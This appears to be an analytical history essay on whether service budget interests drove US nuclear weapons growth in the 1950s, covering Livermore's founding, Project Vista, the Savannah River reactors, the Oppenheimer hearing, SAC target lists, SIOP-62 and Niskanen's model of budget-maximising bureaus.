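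Teller was still unhappy. He had asked to lead a separate hydrogen bomb division and had refused the group of about 25 people that he was offered instead. He left in September 1951, when Bradbury put another physicist in charge of the project. A few weeks earlier he had told a staff member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Los Alamos was becoming a secret monopoly whose leaders would attempt only what was almost certain to succeed, without mentioning that they were preparing to build his design.

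The AEC resisted a second laboratory. Its new chairman, Gordon Dean, and Oppenheimer both opposed the idea. A new laboratory would have competed for scientists with Los Alamos, which was already short of them. Neither man was neutral, since Dean's agency ran Los Alamos and Oppenheimer had built it. Oppenheimer also seems not to have been fully open about the dispute. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Fourteen* records that his summary of the advisory committee's December 1951 meeting left out its discussion of a second laboratory.

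The Air Force was Teller's most useful ally. David Griggs, its chief scientist, wanted faster work on hydrogen bombs and argued for it against Oppenheimer. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) disputes the account, often given in popular histories, that the laboratory began when Teller briefed the Secretary of Defense. It gives Griggs a larger part, pointing out that he had known Luis Alvarez and Ernest Lawrence since their wartime work on radar. Air Force leaders threatened to pay for a laboratory of their own if the AEC would not, and the AEC would then have lost its control of weapons design. By late March 1952 Teller had so many supporters in the Pentagon and Congress that the commissioners gave in.

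No new Soviet threat explains why the AEC gave in and agreed to a second laboratory when it did. The Soviet Union had exploded its second and third atomic bombs in the autumn of 1951, and in November the Air Force's own analysts found no sign of a thermonuclear weapon in the debris. The AEC had known Teller's arguments for a year, but the number of powerful people who supported him grew over the winter. This is better evidence that pressure changed a decision than anything in the record of January 1950, although it concerns the creation of a laboratory rather than a weapon.

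### Lawrence's accelerator

The pressure for a second laboratory might have produced a different one, or a longer fight, if Ernest Lawrence had not had an empty naval air station available. Lawrence ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, which had dropped out of most military work after 1945. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, shows that Lawrence returned to this work by proposing a giant particle accelerator that would produce neutrons for making tritium and other bomb materials. The AEC approved a prototype little more than a week after Truman's announcement on the hydrogen bomb. The prototype, a vacuum chamber sixty feet long and sixty feet across, was too big for Berkeley, so it went to the air station at Livermore, forty miles away.

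The University of California would not support what was really a production plant, so Lawrence persuaded Standard Oil to form a subsidiary to build it. He then wanted a production machine a quarter of a mile long, and after that another machine of a new type. The AEC ended the programme in August 1952, after prospectors had found large deposits of uranium in Colorado and new reactors were expected to make the same materials much more cheaply. The prototype had also never run without trouble. The cancellation suggests that profit alone was not enough to get weapons work funded, since the project had a famous scientist, a large company and a local newspaper headline about seven million dollars, and it had begun just before the government started spending freely.

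In December 1951 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner who favoured a second laboratory, approached Lawrence about putting one near Berkeley. Lawrence sent his former student Herbert York to canvass opinion, and in February showed Teller around the existing site at Livermore. Several young Berkeley physicists had already done good work measuring the temperature of a fusion reaction in a 1951 test in the Pacific. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that they had changed their minds about a second laboratory because these physicists and a site were already available. Dean's testimony is probably the better evidence, because Oppenheimer gave his while defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb.

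Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000. Two years later it had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million.

### What competition produced

Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device, with a yield of about ten megatons, on 1 November 1952. Livermore, the second laboratory, had opened two months earlier and had no part in the design. The country therefore did not need a second laboratory to get the hydrogen bomb, though Teller and the Air Force had given that as the main reason for creating one.

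Livermore's first designs, tested in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini in 1954, gave yields so far below what the designers expected that observers called them fizzles. Hacker finds that these failures did little to slow the laboratory's growth. The budget explanation would predict growth without results, but this growth is not conclusive evidence for it. The AEC had set up a laboratory of inexperienced people to try what Los Alamos had passed over, so some failures were to be expected.

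Critics say that two laboratories, each needing work, designed weapons that nobody had required. The founders' intentions are unclear. The historian Sybil Francis, whose work is described in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), says that Lawrence gathered young scientists to compete with Los Alamos and to design radically different weapons. York's first formal plan was much more modest, with the staff mostly measuring Los Alamos's tests and doing some longer-range work on new ideas. The AEC never gave Livermore a precise mission, so the laboratory was free to grow into a rival.

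But designers went beyond military requests even without a rival laboratory. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* notes that Los Alamos had not designed its early bombs at the military's request. By 1948, when it was still the only weapons laboratory, its staff were already sketching a "light" bomb, a "very light" one, and a bomb that would penetrate water. This looks like technical momentum, though it is hard to distinguish from a search for work.

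The fate of Livermore's projects depended on whether a military service wanted them. Its early interest in small fission weapons suited the Army, which wanted atomic shells between 8 and 11 inches across, and the Air Force, which foresaw nuclear anti-aircraft missiles. In 1954 Livermore's leaders also discussed a 10,000-megaton bomb, with about a thousand times the yield of the first hydrogen device, but no service needed it and nobody built it.

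The best example of a laboratory creating a requirement came in 1956, when Teller told the Navy that Livermore could soon make a warhead of about a megaton that was light enough for a small missile. The Navy had been planning a much larger missile, but it changed its plans and built Polaris. Although Polaris began with a laboratory's offer, as critics of the laboratories would expect, it probably made nuclear war less likely, because an enemy could not easily find the submarines that carried it, and their crews did not need to fire on a warning that might be false.

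Defenders of the two laboratories reply that competition made weapons more efficient and safer. But Los Alamos had made large gains in efficiency before it had a competitor. It held three tests in 1948, partly because the deteriorating reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, could not supply enough plutonium. The laboratory was trying to get more yield from less material, and the tests led to bombs that factories could assemble from standard parts. Competition may have sped up later gains. Greater efficiency did not mean a smaller arsenal, however, because plutonium saved on one bomb could be used in the next.

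The second laboratory's defenders have a better argument on safety in principle, because a second group of designers can catch errors that the first has missed, but the record is mixed. Crews kept the cores of the early bombs separate until they were needed. The compact warheads of the later 1950s had the core sealed inside, so designers had to make sure that an accidental fire or blow could not set off a nuclear explosion. Livermore protected the Polaris warhead with a mechanical device inside the core, but engineers later found that the device could jam and leave the warhead a dud. Some of the safety work that competition encouraged therefore dealt with problems that compact designs had created.

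### Battlefield weapons and Project Vista

Oppenheimer had argued since about 1948 for tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against armies and airfields rather than cities. Borghi's *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity* compares this campaign with Oppenheimer's efforts for international control of atomic energy and against the hydrogen bomb. Those two efforts failed, but this one succeeded because the armed services came to want what he was recommending.

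The Army had good reason to want nuclear weapons of its own. If the next war consisted of SAC bombing Soviet cities, the Army would have little to do and little claim on the budget. Nuclear weapons would give it a part in the main mission. It developed a 280-millimetre cannon, which fired a nuclear shell in Nevada in May 1953. The Army also had a real military problem. The Soviet Union had far more troops in Europe than the Western allies, and after Korea an invasion no longer seemed far-fetched. Both the budget and the Soviet threat gave the Army reason to want these weapons, so its enthusiasm alone cannot show which mattered more.

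Project Vista turned these ideas into a plan. In 1951 the three services commissioned the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study how ground and air forces could defend Western Europe. Caltech's president, Lee DuBridge, led the study. He had joined Oppenheimer in 1949 in opposing any development of the hydrogen bomb. Years later, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lee DuBridge’s Interview*, he was still describing the confusion over tactical and strategic use.

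Oppenheimer helped write Vista's chapter on atomic weapons. The chapter proposed dividing the country's bomb material among strategic bombing, tactical use and a reserve. An early draft also suggested announcing that SAC would not bomb Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union attacked cities first.

The Air Force saw this as an attack on its position. SAC had assumed that nearly all the material was for its own bombs, and dividing it three ways would have left SAC with fewer weapons however much money Congress voted. The proposal about cities also threatened its doctrine. In December 1951 Oppenheimer, DuBridge and others went to Paris to win over Eisenhower, then the allied commander in Europe. They softened the chapter after Air Force officers there objected. The Air Force still disliked the final report of early 1952 and kept it from circulating.

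The officers were defending a doctrine as well as a budget share. They objected strongly to the plan even though it gave the Air Force much of the tactical work, since aircraft would have delivered many of the battlefield bombs. SAC stood to lose by the plan, but the Air Force as a whole may not have. The interest belonged to a command within a service, a narrower interest than most versions of the budget explanation assume.

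Vista aimed to keep nuclear war away from cities, and while fissile material was scarce, its plan could have restrained SAC by giving some of SAC's supply to other forces. Once the country could make enough for everyone, tactical weapons were added to strategic ones instead of replacing them. By then, the scientists who had tried to stop one kind of nuclear weapon had supplied respectable arguments for several others. These weapons also created dangers of their own. A nuclear shell near the front might be captured, which gave a commander a reason to use it early.

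In a 1953 essay quoted in johnw's *The essay candor about policy*, Oppenheimer wrote that tactical weapons had entered the plans for defending Europe and that their uses "continue to ramify and multiply". Europeans, he wrote, knew little about what the weapons were or how anyone would use them.

### Tritium, plutonium and the new reactors

In 1949 the United States could make tritium only by making less plutonium. Splitting uranium atoms in a reactor releases neutrons. When ordinary uranium, uranium-238, absorbs a neutron, it decays into an atom of plutonium. When lithium-6 absorbs one, it splits into an atom of tritium and an atom of helium. A given number of spare neutrons therefore makes the same number of atoms of either material. But a plutonium atom has about 80 times the mass of a tritium atom (239 units versus 3), so a reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium makes about 80 kilograms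 less plutonium.

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so making a kilogram of tritium meant forgoing the plutonium for about 13 such bombs. In November 1950 Oppenheimer's committee estimated that Teller's original Super would need at least 3 to 5 kilograms of tritium. Making that much would have meant forgoing the plutonium for roughly 40 to 65 Nagasaki bombs, when the whole American stockpile was about 300.

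New reactors would avoid the choice, and several people wanted to build them. Lawrence was the first to push for one. In October 1949 he came to Washington to propose a reactor at Berkeley, and was confident enough to name Alvarez as its director. He also tried to get General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organisation, to persuade the Joint Chiefs to issue a formal requirement for a hydrogen bomb. Lawrence was thus trying to arrange military demand for the material he hoped to make. Enrico Fermi pointed out that Berkeley had no experience with reactors, and the AEC gave the work to others.

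Truman approved two reactors in June 1950 and three more by October, all at a new site on the Savannah River in South Carolina. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, links the new production goals of 1950 to the war in Korea and then discusses the effects of China's entry into the war. When construction began in early 1951, Los Alamos still could not say how much tritium it would need. By October 1951 the new bomb design had made large amounts of tritium unnecessary, which removed most of the original reason for building the reactors.

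The Savannah River reactors went ahead anyway, but they are a poor example of a programme outliving its justification, which is one of the signs of budget interest. They had two purposes from the start, because their use of heavy water made them suitable for producing either tritium or plutonium. Oppenheimer's committee had itself recommended reactors of this type in April 1950, and as early as 1947 it had considered more than tripling plutonium production.

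The chemical company du Pont, the largest contractor, does not seem to have driven the expansion either. It had built the wartime reactors at Hanford and had not wanted to keep running them after the war. The government had to bring it back for the Savannah River plant, and it took the job for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Other firms made money from the expansion, but du Pont was not lobbying for the work.

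The services and their allies in Congress pushed harder. In the summer of 1949, before the Soviet test, Nichols and other officers were already demanding much more bomb material than the AEC's plants could supply. Nichols once told Eisenhower, then still a general, that the stockpile should run into the thousands. Senator McMahon and his staff director, William Borden, agreed that the country could never have too many bombs. At the end of 1950, with five reactors approved, Borden still thought the AEC was not making an all-out effort.

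The demand for more production began before the Korean War, and the war removed the main obstacle to meeting it. The government then added a third large uranium enrichment plant, in Ohio, and two more big reactors at Hanford. Truman would probably have approved some expansion without the war, since he had already approved the first two reactors, but it is hard to believe that he would have approved all of it.

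According to declassified government figures, the United States had 299 nuclear warheads in 1950, 2,422 in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, an increase of about eightfold in each five-year period. No plan in 1950 called for 18,000 warheads. But reactors and enrichment plants are slow and expensive to build and much cheaper to run, so most of the material ordered during the Korean emergency arrived after it was over. By then the laboratories had designs that needed less material per warhead, and each service could ask for bombs, shells, depth charges or missile warheads without reducing another's supply.

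Production capacity made this growth possible, but the military still had to request the warheads, and a large part of the demand came from SAC's lengthening target lists. When bomb material was scarce, the services competed for a fixed amount, so each had a reason to question what the others wanted. That check disappeared once material became plentiful. The stockpile grew fastest when the services had less reason to compete, although the budget explanation usually describes them as fighting for shares.

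### The Oppenheimer hearing

The government had settled most of these disputes before they came up at Oppenheimer's hearing. In November 1953 Borden, who had left the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Lewis Strauss was now chairman of the AEC, and Nichols, now its general manager, signed the charges against Oppenheimer. Most of them concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but they also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and of slowing work on it after Truman's decision.

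A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Griggs testified about Vista and the second laboratory, and Teller said that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. DuBridge was among those who supported Oppenheimer. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason. The AEC then ruled against him by four votes to one, relying instead on his associations and what it called defects of character. The US government annulled that decision in 2022.

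McMillan (2018), in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, presents the case as the outcome of a quarrel over policy. Strauss believed that security depended on more numerous and more powerful nuclear weapons, while Oppenheimer thought that "more and bigger" weapons would lead the Soviet Union to follow. This account describes Oppenheimer's view of bigger weapons fairly, but it is too kind to him on numbers, because he had wanted more weapons too. His opponents objected to the kinds of weapons he wanted and to his choice of who should get them.

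The hearing affected the advice the government received. Strauss and Nichols had shown other scientists that a consultant who questioned the Air Force's preferred weapons could lose his clearance, and with it access to the secrets he needed to question them. The hearing did not determine whether the country would buy any of these weapons, since Livermore was already large, the Army had its atomic cannon, and the Savannah River reactors were starting up. Personal dislike and the anti-communist mood of the time also did much to bring the hearing about, so it would be wrong to treat it simply as a budget fight.

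## Air Force budgets and the growth of target lists, 1953–1960

Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and wanted to spend less on defence than Truman had spent during the Korean War. He worried that decades of heavy military spending would stunt the economy and turn the country into a garrison state. His strategy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons to hold the cost down. The United States would threaten "massive retaliation" against communist attacks in Europe or Asia, so it would not have to match the Soviet army or fight another war like Korea. The threat would be believable at least while the Soviet nuclear force remained small and open to attack.

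### Who gained from the New Look

The Air Force gained the most because its bombers carried most of the nuclear weapons. Its budget authority rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, according to *The End of Overkill* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. The Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33 to 45 per cent, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 per cent.

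Friedman and his co-authors conclude that the increase essentially came out of the other two services' budgets, but this holds only after adjusting for inflation. The shares imply that the whole budget grew in cash from about $35 billion to about $41 billion. That growth covered most of the Air Force's extra $7 billion, and the Army and Navy together lost less than $2 billion. But they put the Air Force's gain after inflation at only about 25 per cent. On that measure, the whole budget shrank, and the Army and Navy lost more than a quarter of their buying power.

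The Army had particular reason to worry because Eisenhower hoped to bring its six divisions home from West Germany once the allies could afford their own defence. General Maxwell Taylor, who became Army chief of staff in 1955, retired in frustration and complained about the Army's reduced share in his book *The Uncertain Trumpet*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005), Taylor thought a few hundred reliable missiles and a shrinking number of bombers would be enough for retaliation.

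Eisenhower chose the New Look to save money, and the Air Force benefited because it already had the bombers, so its gain does not show that it caused the policy. A better test of the budget explanation is whether the Strategic Air Command then asked for more weapons than its mission needed, and whether it got them.

### From targets to requirements

SAC based its weapons requests on target lists. In 1948 American planners expected to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The historian David Alan Rosenberg describes how the lists later changed in a paper in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). In 1949 the Joint Chiefs added targets whose loss would slow a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, such as refineries and power stations. In August 1950 they gave first priority to the Soviet forces that could deliver atomic bombs. Bombers can use many airfields, so this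 category could grow much more than a list of large cities. By 1955 it included some 960 airfields.

Such a list could grow because the Soviet Union had built something new, as the action–reaction explanation predicts, or because American intelligence had found something that was already there. Better intelligence therefore produced larger requirements even if the threat had not changed.

A study that Strategic Air Command finished in June 1956, on the weapons it would need in 1959, shows how much its target lists had grown. Its more than 800 pages list over 1,100 airfields and over 1,200 cities, from East Germany to China. Moscow had 179 aiming points and Leningrad 145, and the targets in every city included "population" as well as factories and headquarters. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, obtained the study and published it in 2015.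 Censors removed the number of weapons for each target but left many of the planning assumptions.

SAC wanted a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target connected with Soviet air power, which might mean cratering a runway or an underground bunker. Its planners counted only blast damage, because they considered heat and radiation "relatively ineffective". They intended to explode bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons at ground level to maximize the blast damage, although this would spread much more fallout, including over friendly troops. SAC also asked for a 60-megaton bomb. Its planners accepted that two commands might attack the same important airfield, in case one failed.

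These assumptions were not necessarily dishonest. The planners feared that Soviet bombers could strike very quickly, leaving little time to attack a target again. Lynn Eden, whose work the National Security Archive cites, traced the emphasis on blast to the Air Force's experience of bombing in the Second World War. Habit can raise a requirement as much as a wish for a larger budget can, and the documents do not show how much each contributed.

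The number of weapons needed depends heavily on how certain planners want to be of destroying each target. Suppose each weapon has a probability p of reaching and destroying its target, and the weapons succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one half, two weapons give a 75 per cent chance, three give about 88 per cent and five give about 97 per cent. Raising the standard from 75 to 97 per cent therefore takes three more weapons per target.

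In February 1961 Herbert York, who had helped to set up Livermore and now directed research at the Pentagon, told Robert McNamara that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the necessary force, and that raising it to 99 per cent would double the force (Burr 2004, *The Creation of SIOP-62*). The formula gives the same result. If p is the probability that a single weapon causes the required damage, reaching a probability P takes ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p) weapons, and this number exactly doubles when P rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Planners could therefore double the number of weapons required without adding any targets.

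### The first joint war plan

By the late 1950s the Navy and the regional commanders also had nuclear weapons, and their plans often assigned several weapons to the same target. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a former Air Force chief, proposed one national target list and one plan, and suggested that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, prepare the plan. Eisenhower approved a version of this a year later, over the Navy's protests. Power took charge of a joint planning staff at his headquarters in Omaha. Its first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

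The planners identified 3,729 installations and grouped them into 1,060 aiming points. They classed 800 of these points as military. The President could order the attack in retaliation, or before a Soviet attack arrived if he had warning of it. The table gives Rosenberg's totals for the plan and estimates of deaths in the Soviet Union and China that Burr takes from the writer Fred Kaplan. Counts of the alert force differ slightly between documents.

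| | Force on alert | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Warning needed | 15 minutes | 14 hours or more |
| Bombers and missiles | 1,004 | 2,244 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| Aiming points | More than 650 | 1,060 |
| Total yield | About 2,100 megatons | More than 7,800 megatons |
| Estimated deaths | 175 million | 285 million |

The full force would have sent an average of three weapons to each aiming point. The required assurance that a weapon would arrive ranged from 75 to 97 per cent, depending on the target. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki yielded 22 kilotons. When McNamara asked how many weapons the rules would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, the planners answered three, of 80 kilotons each.

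The Defense Atomic Support Agency, a Pentagon body, disagreed that this was excessive. Its study found that the alert force was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the required level of damage to industry. But the agency assessed the effect of one weapon on a given factory, while the plan often assigned several to the same target. It also accepted the required level of damage, which the critics wanted to change.

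The Army and Navy disputed many of SAC's assumptions before the plan was final. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force colonel, writes in his memoir that he got around these disputes by advising Power to present the plan only as the best use of the forces available, and to say nothing about whether those forces were adequate. Power asked the Army and Navy representatives which aiming points they wanted changed, and accepted every change. He could then tell the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, that nobody disagreed about the plan itself. Gates insisted on approval by the next morning.

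Kent's manoeuvre meant that SIOP-62 took the existing force as given. General George Decker, the Army chief, complained that the plan only reflected what the available forces could do. The plan therefore cannot explain why the United States already had more than 3,000 weapons to assign, but its assumptions could still affect what the country bought next. By Kent's own account, the Army and Navy feared that the Air Force was overestimating how well Soviet factories could withstand an explosion, and that this would raise the requirement for bombers and warheads.

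### Rosenberg and the origins of overkill

Rosenberg made his main argument in "The Origins of Overkill", a 1983 article in *International Security*. As Burr summarises it, SAC's growing power and independence gave the Air Force a decisive advantage in the bureaucratic conflict over nuclear strategy. Intelligence estimates encouraged its demands for weapons to strike an ever longer list of targets. Eisenhower shared the Army and Navy's serious doubts, but none of them could change the result.

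In November 1958 Eisenhower heard a briefing on a retaliatory attack that would drop a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He said that human beings could endure only so much devastation. He asked which targets would paralyse the Soviet Union most economically, without "100 per cent pulverization", and whether military or urban targets were better for deterrence. The committee's study instead considered which targets would allow the United States to prevail in a war, a much more demanding aim than deterrence. It recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban targets. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, noted that this meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. In February 1960 Eisenhower accepted the study as a basis for planning.

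Kistiakowsky went to Omaha that November and came back doubtful about the required levels of damage. He thought they might produce overkill and "unjustified" demands for additional forces. Eisenhower, who had about two months left in office, told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". In Rosenberg's interpretation, Eisenhower now saw that the SIOP might be "an engine generating escalating force requirements".

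Kistiakowsky is an especially useful witness because he had no service budget to defend, yet he reached much the same conclusion as SAC's rivals. He still recommended putting the plan into effect, calling it the best that anyone could expect in the circumstances.

In Rosenberg's later paper, Eisenhower looks less like a president defeated by the Air Force. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed that the United States initially use nuclear weapons only against attacking forces and reserve an unrestricted offensive for retaliation in kind. Eisenhower was content with existing policy, which treated nuclear weapons as available like any others. He believed that a more terrible threat would better deter the Soviet Union. He also knew that limits on the weapons would help Democrats who accused him of leaving the country weak. In March 1959 his administration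 adopted war aims that required the United States to prevail as well as survive, so a planner who asked for enough weapons to win was following presidential policy.

Rosenberg also gives weight to causes outside the Pentagon, especially the Soviet advantage in conventional forces in Europe and the threat from Soviet nuclear weapons. His evidence supports the claim that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had unusual freedom to decide what it needed and used that freedom to ask for a great deal. It does not show how much of the request came from a wish for money and how much from SAC's belief that it would have to win a nuclear war.

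### The Navy's criticism and Polaris

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations from 1955 to 1961, was the most persistent critic of SAC's methods. He objected that the planners ignored fire and radiation and counted weapons that missed their targets as doing no damage, although misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". He also thought a 97 per cent assurance of hitting 202 aiming points was excessive. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, worried about fallout from his own side's bombs. The Navy also found that SAC used its computers for less than 5 per cent of the targeting work, though SAC had cited them as a reason to do the planning in Omaha.

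These were good objections, but the Navy also had an interest in the outcome. It was building the Polaris submarines, and a smaller role for SAC would leave it more money and more of the mission.

The Navy had not always wanted that mission. Norman Polmar explains in his paper for the Naval Historical Center that Burke's predecessor, Admiral Robert Carney, had forbidden officers to campaign for sea-based ballistic missiles. The Navy's leaders remembered losing the fight over the B-36 and did not want another with the Air Force. They also feared having to pay for a missile out of the Navy's regular budget. Budget interests can therefore lead a service to oppose a weapon as well as support it, since a service may see a new programme that brings no new money as a threat to its existing ships and aircraft.

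Burke overrode this opposition and set up a separate office to develop a naval missile. He chose its director carefully because he expected the Navy's aviators to resist a weapon that might take over their role in nuclear bombing. In February 1957 he called for a submarine missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles by 1965. The government sped up the work after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles, whose range was shorter than Burke had called for.

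Burke's case for Polaris rested on finite deterrence, or minimum deterrence, the doctrine that the United States should keep only enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a Soviet attack. Because submarines were hard to find, the country would not need many spare weapons on land. In 1959 the Navy argued that the ability to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet cities was enough and that 45 Polaris submarines would come close to providing it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, people who wanted to save money liked the idea, but the government judged it too risky.

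This doctrine suited the Navy's Polaris missile, which in its early version could destroy a city but was not accurate enough to destroy a well-protected military target. Friedman and colleagues argue that SAC's leaders opposed limited nuclear attacks until Polaris threatened their mission. The Air Force then began to promote a strategy of attacking Soviet military forces while sparing cities, which required weapons more accurate than Polaris. The strategy came from the RAND Corporation, an Air Force contractor, and had serious intellectual supporters there, but the timing of the Air Force's conversion is still suspicious.

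The Navy's criticism could be right even though the Navy had an interest in making it. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had much less at stake because the Marines had only a marginal nuclear role. He objected that the plan would kill millions of Chinese even if China had stayed out of the war. His objection and Kistiakowsky's are better evidence of excess than Burke's, but neither showed that 45 submarines would be enough.

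### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

William Niskanen, an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, later offered a general theory of why public agencies produce too much. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) assumes that officials try to get the largest possible budget because their salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it. Officials who sincerely want to serve the public also need money to do so. Niskanen called the Defense Department a "pure" bureau, meaning that it exchanges its whole output for a whole budget instead of selling units at a price. It can therefore make its sponsor an all-or-nothing offer.

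Niskanen developed the model in a 1971 book. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) sets out its mathematics. Q is the quantity the bureau produces, such as the number of bombers. The sponsor values Q bombers at aQ − bQ², so each additional bomber is worth less than the last. Q bombers cost cQ + dQ², so each additional bomber costs more than the last.

The sponsor does best where the difference between value and cost is greatest. At that point one more bomber is worth exactly what it costs:

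a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, so Q = (a − c)/2(b + d).

The bureau wants a bigger budget than this. If it can extract the full value that the sponsor places on the bombers, it can keep expanding until total value only just covers total cost:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², so Q = (a − c)/(b + d).

This is exactly twice the quantity that the sponsor would choose.

Suppose that a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1. The sponsor prefers 20 bombers, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800, for a net benefit of 800. The bureau doubles output to 40 bombers and triples spending to 2,400, which is also what the bombers are worth, so the net benefit is zero. At 40 bombers, one more would be worth about 20 and cost about 100.

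The doubling result has a limit. The sponsor's total valuation peaks at Q = a/2b, which is 50 in this example, and any larger output would bring a smaller budget. If costs are low enough, the bureau stops at that output and spends the surplus on things such as unnecessary staff. In this example the budget cannot cover costs beyond an output of 40, so the limit does not apply.

Miller and Moe object that the model gives the bureau too much power. In the model, the legislature reveals the most it would pay for every level of output and then lets the bureau choose, although in practice the legislature makes the final decision. Niskanen defended the model by arguing that committees favourable to a bureau can present the full legislature with a single proposal to accept or reject. Miller and Moe reply that he did not build those committees into his model, and that studies of Congress had often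 found appropriations committees frugal. When they modelled bargaining between the bureau and the committee explicitly, they found that a bureau that wanted the largest budget did not necessarily produce too much, and that how the legislature organised its oversight mattered more.

SAC also differed from Niskanen's model in the source of its advantage. In the model, a bureau has an advantage because only it knows the true cost of what it produces. SAC had one mainly because it controlled the argument about value. Its officers prepared the target lists and much of the analysis of how many weapons each target needed. Niskanen recognised that bureaus try to increase demand, and gave the military "requirement", to be met regardless of cost, as an example. With the same numbers as before, if SAC's analysis convinces the sponsor that a is 120 instead of 100, the sponsor will buy 25 bombers instead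 of 20, even if it has full control and SAC cannot make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

### Did rivalry restrain the services?

Eisenhower set limits on total spending and left the services to compete for shares, unlike the passive sponsor in Niskanen's model. In 1956 his administration cut the planned number of ICBMs from 120 to 80 and of intermediate-range missiles from 120 to 60. It lowered the priority of the missile programme in March 1957 and kept making cuts until Sputnik. The Air Force had a strong interest in these missiles and still lost funding, so its influence was limited while the President was willing to resist it.

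Niskanen thought that competition between agencies would make them more efficient, and warned against merging agencies that did similar work. The Pentagon's experience in the 1950s partly supports this view. In 1957 Army and Navy planners jointly examined SAC's weapons requirements and concluded that SAC was assigning more weapons to its targets than necessary. Outsiders without access to secret plans would have found it very hard to make that case. The two services also proposed a shorter list of targets for a force that had already suffered a Soviet attack. They hoped to move money from nuclear weapons to conventional forces.

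But the services criticised each other's weapons more readily than they limited their own. The Army had reason to call SAC's requirements inflated, but its own called for more weapons than the country would ever build. Rosenberg reports that Army leaders in 1956 and 1957 were considering a total requirement of 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 104,000 for the battlefield. They expected a typical field army to use 423 in a single day of intense fighting.

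Rivalry also produced overlapping weapons. The historian Jacob Neufeld, writing in the same collection as Rosenberg, found that in the early years no service was eager to spend scarce money on missiles, but each was determined not to lose the mission to another. The Air Force developed an intermediate-range missile called Thor while the Army developed a similar one called Jupiter, and the government deployed 60 Thors and 45 Jupiters. Polaris repeated this overlap on a larger scale. Admiral Ruthven Libby wanted the submarines to replace much of SAC's force, and Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, wondered why they should not. Burke publicly denied wanting to take over another service's function, and Eisenhower never argued that Polaris should replace the Air Force's missiles. The United States ended up with bombers, land-based missiles and submarines.

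Limiting a service's budget did little to limit warheads, because the Atomic Energy Commission paid for them. In Niskanen's terms, an extra warhead cost the service close to nothing, so it had little reason to stop asking for more until another one had no value. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs' stated requirements would have doubled the stockpile by the end of the decade, but McNamara refused to buy that many.

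Rivalry under a fixed budget probably restrained total spending somewhat, because a service could expand only by taking money from another. It did much less to limit the number of weapons or the variety of delivery systems. The services gave Eisenhower good evidence that some requirements were too high, but only he could act on it by canceling a program, and he usually settled for giving each service part of the mission.

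### The margin for a surprise attack

SAC's defenders had a strong reason to want more weapons than a count of targets would suggest. Soviet forces might attack first, destroy many bombers on the ground and shoot down others on their way. American planners also did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or where it was putting them. Twining argued that the need to prevail was so vital that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side".

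The possible losses justified a large margin of extra weapons. The Army and Navy assumed, when they drew up their shorter target list, that only a quarter of the American force would survive a Soviet first strike. If a quarter of SIOP-62's 3,267 weapons had survived, and three-quarters of those had reached their targets, about 610 would have arrived. A force of 400 weapons with the same losses would have delivered only 75. But 610 weapons would still have been three for each of the 200 cities on the Navy's list. That margin was generous for deterring an attack by threatening cities, but it looked much thinner to officers ordered to win the war by destroying more than a thousand targets.

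SAC could also have protected its bombers against surprise attack without buying more of them, by putting them in hardened shelters, but it resisted doing so. General Curtis LeMay, its commander until 1957, argued that the enemy could build more powerful bombs to destroy the shelters, and that the first attack would ruin the runways anyway. The argument had some force, but Friedman and his co-authors point out that SAC preferred to make up for the danger by buying more bombers, which increased its budget, and that it planned to strike first in any case. SAC did agree to keep some bombers in the air and to launch others on warning. Both measures helped the force survive, but they depended on good communications to recall the aircraft after a false alarm.

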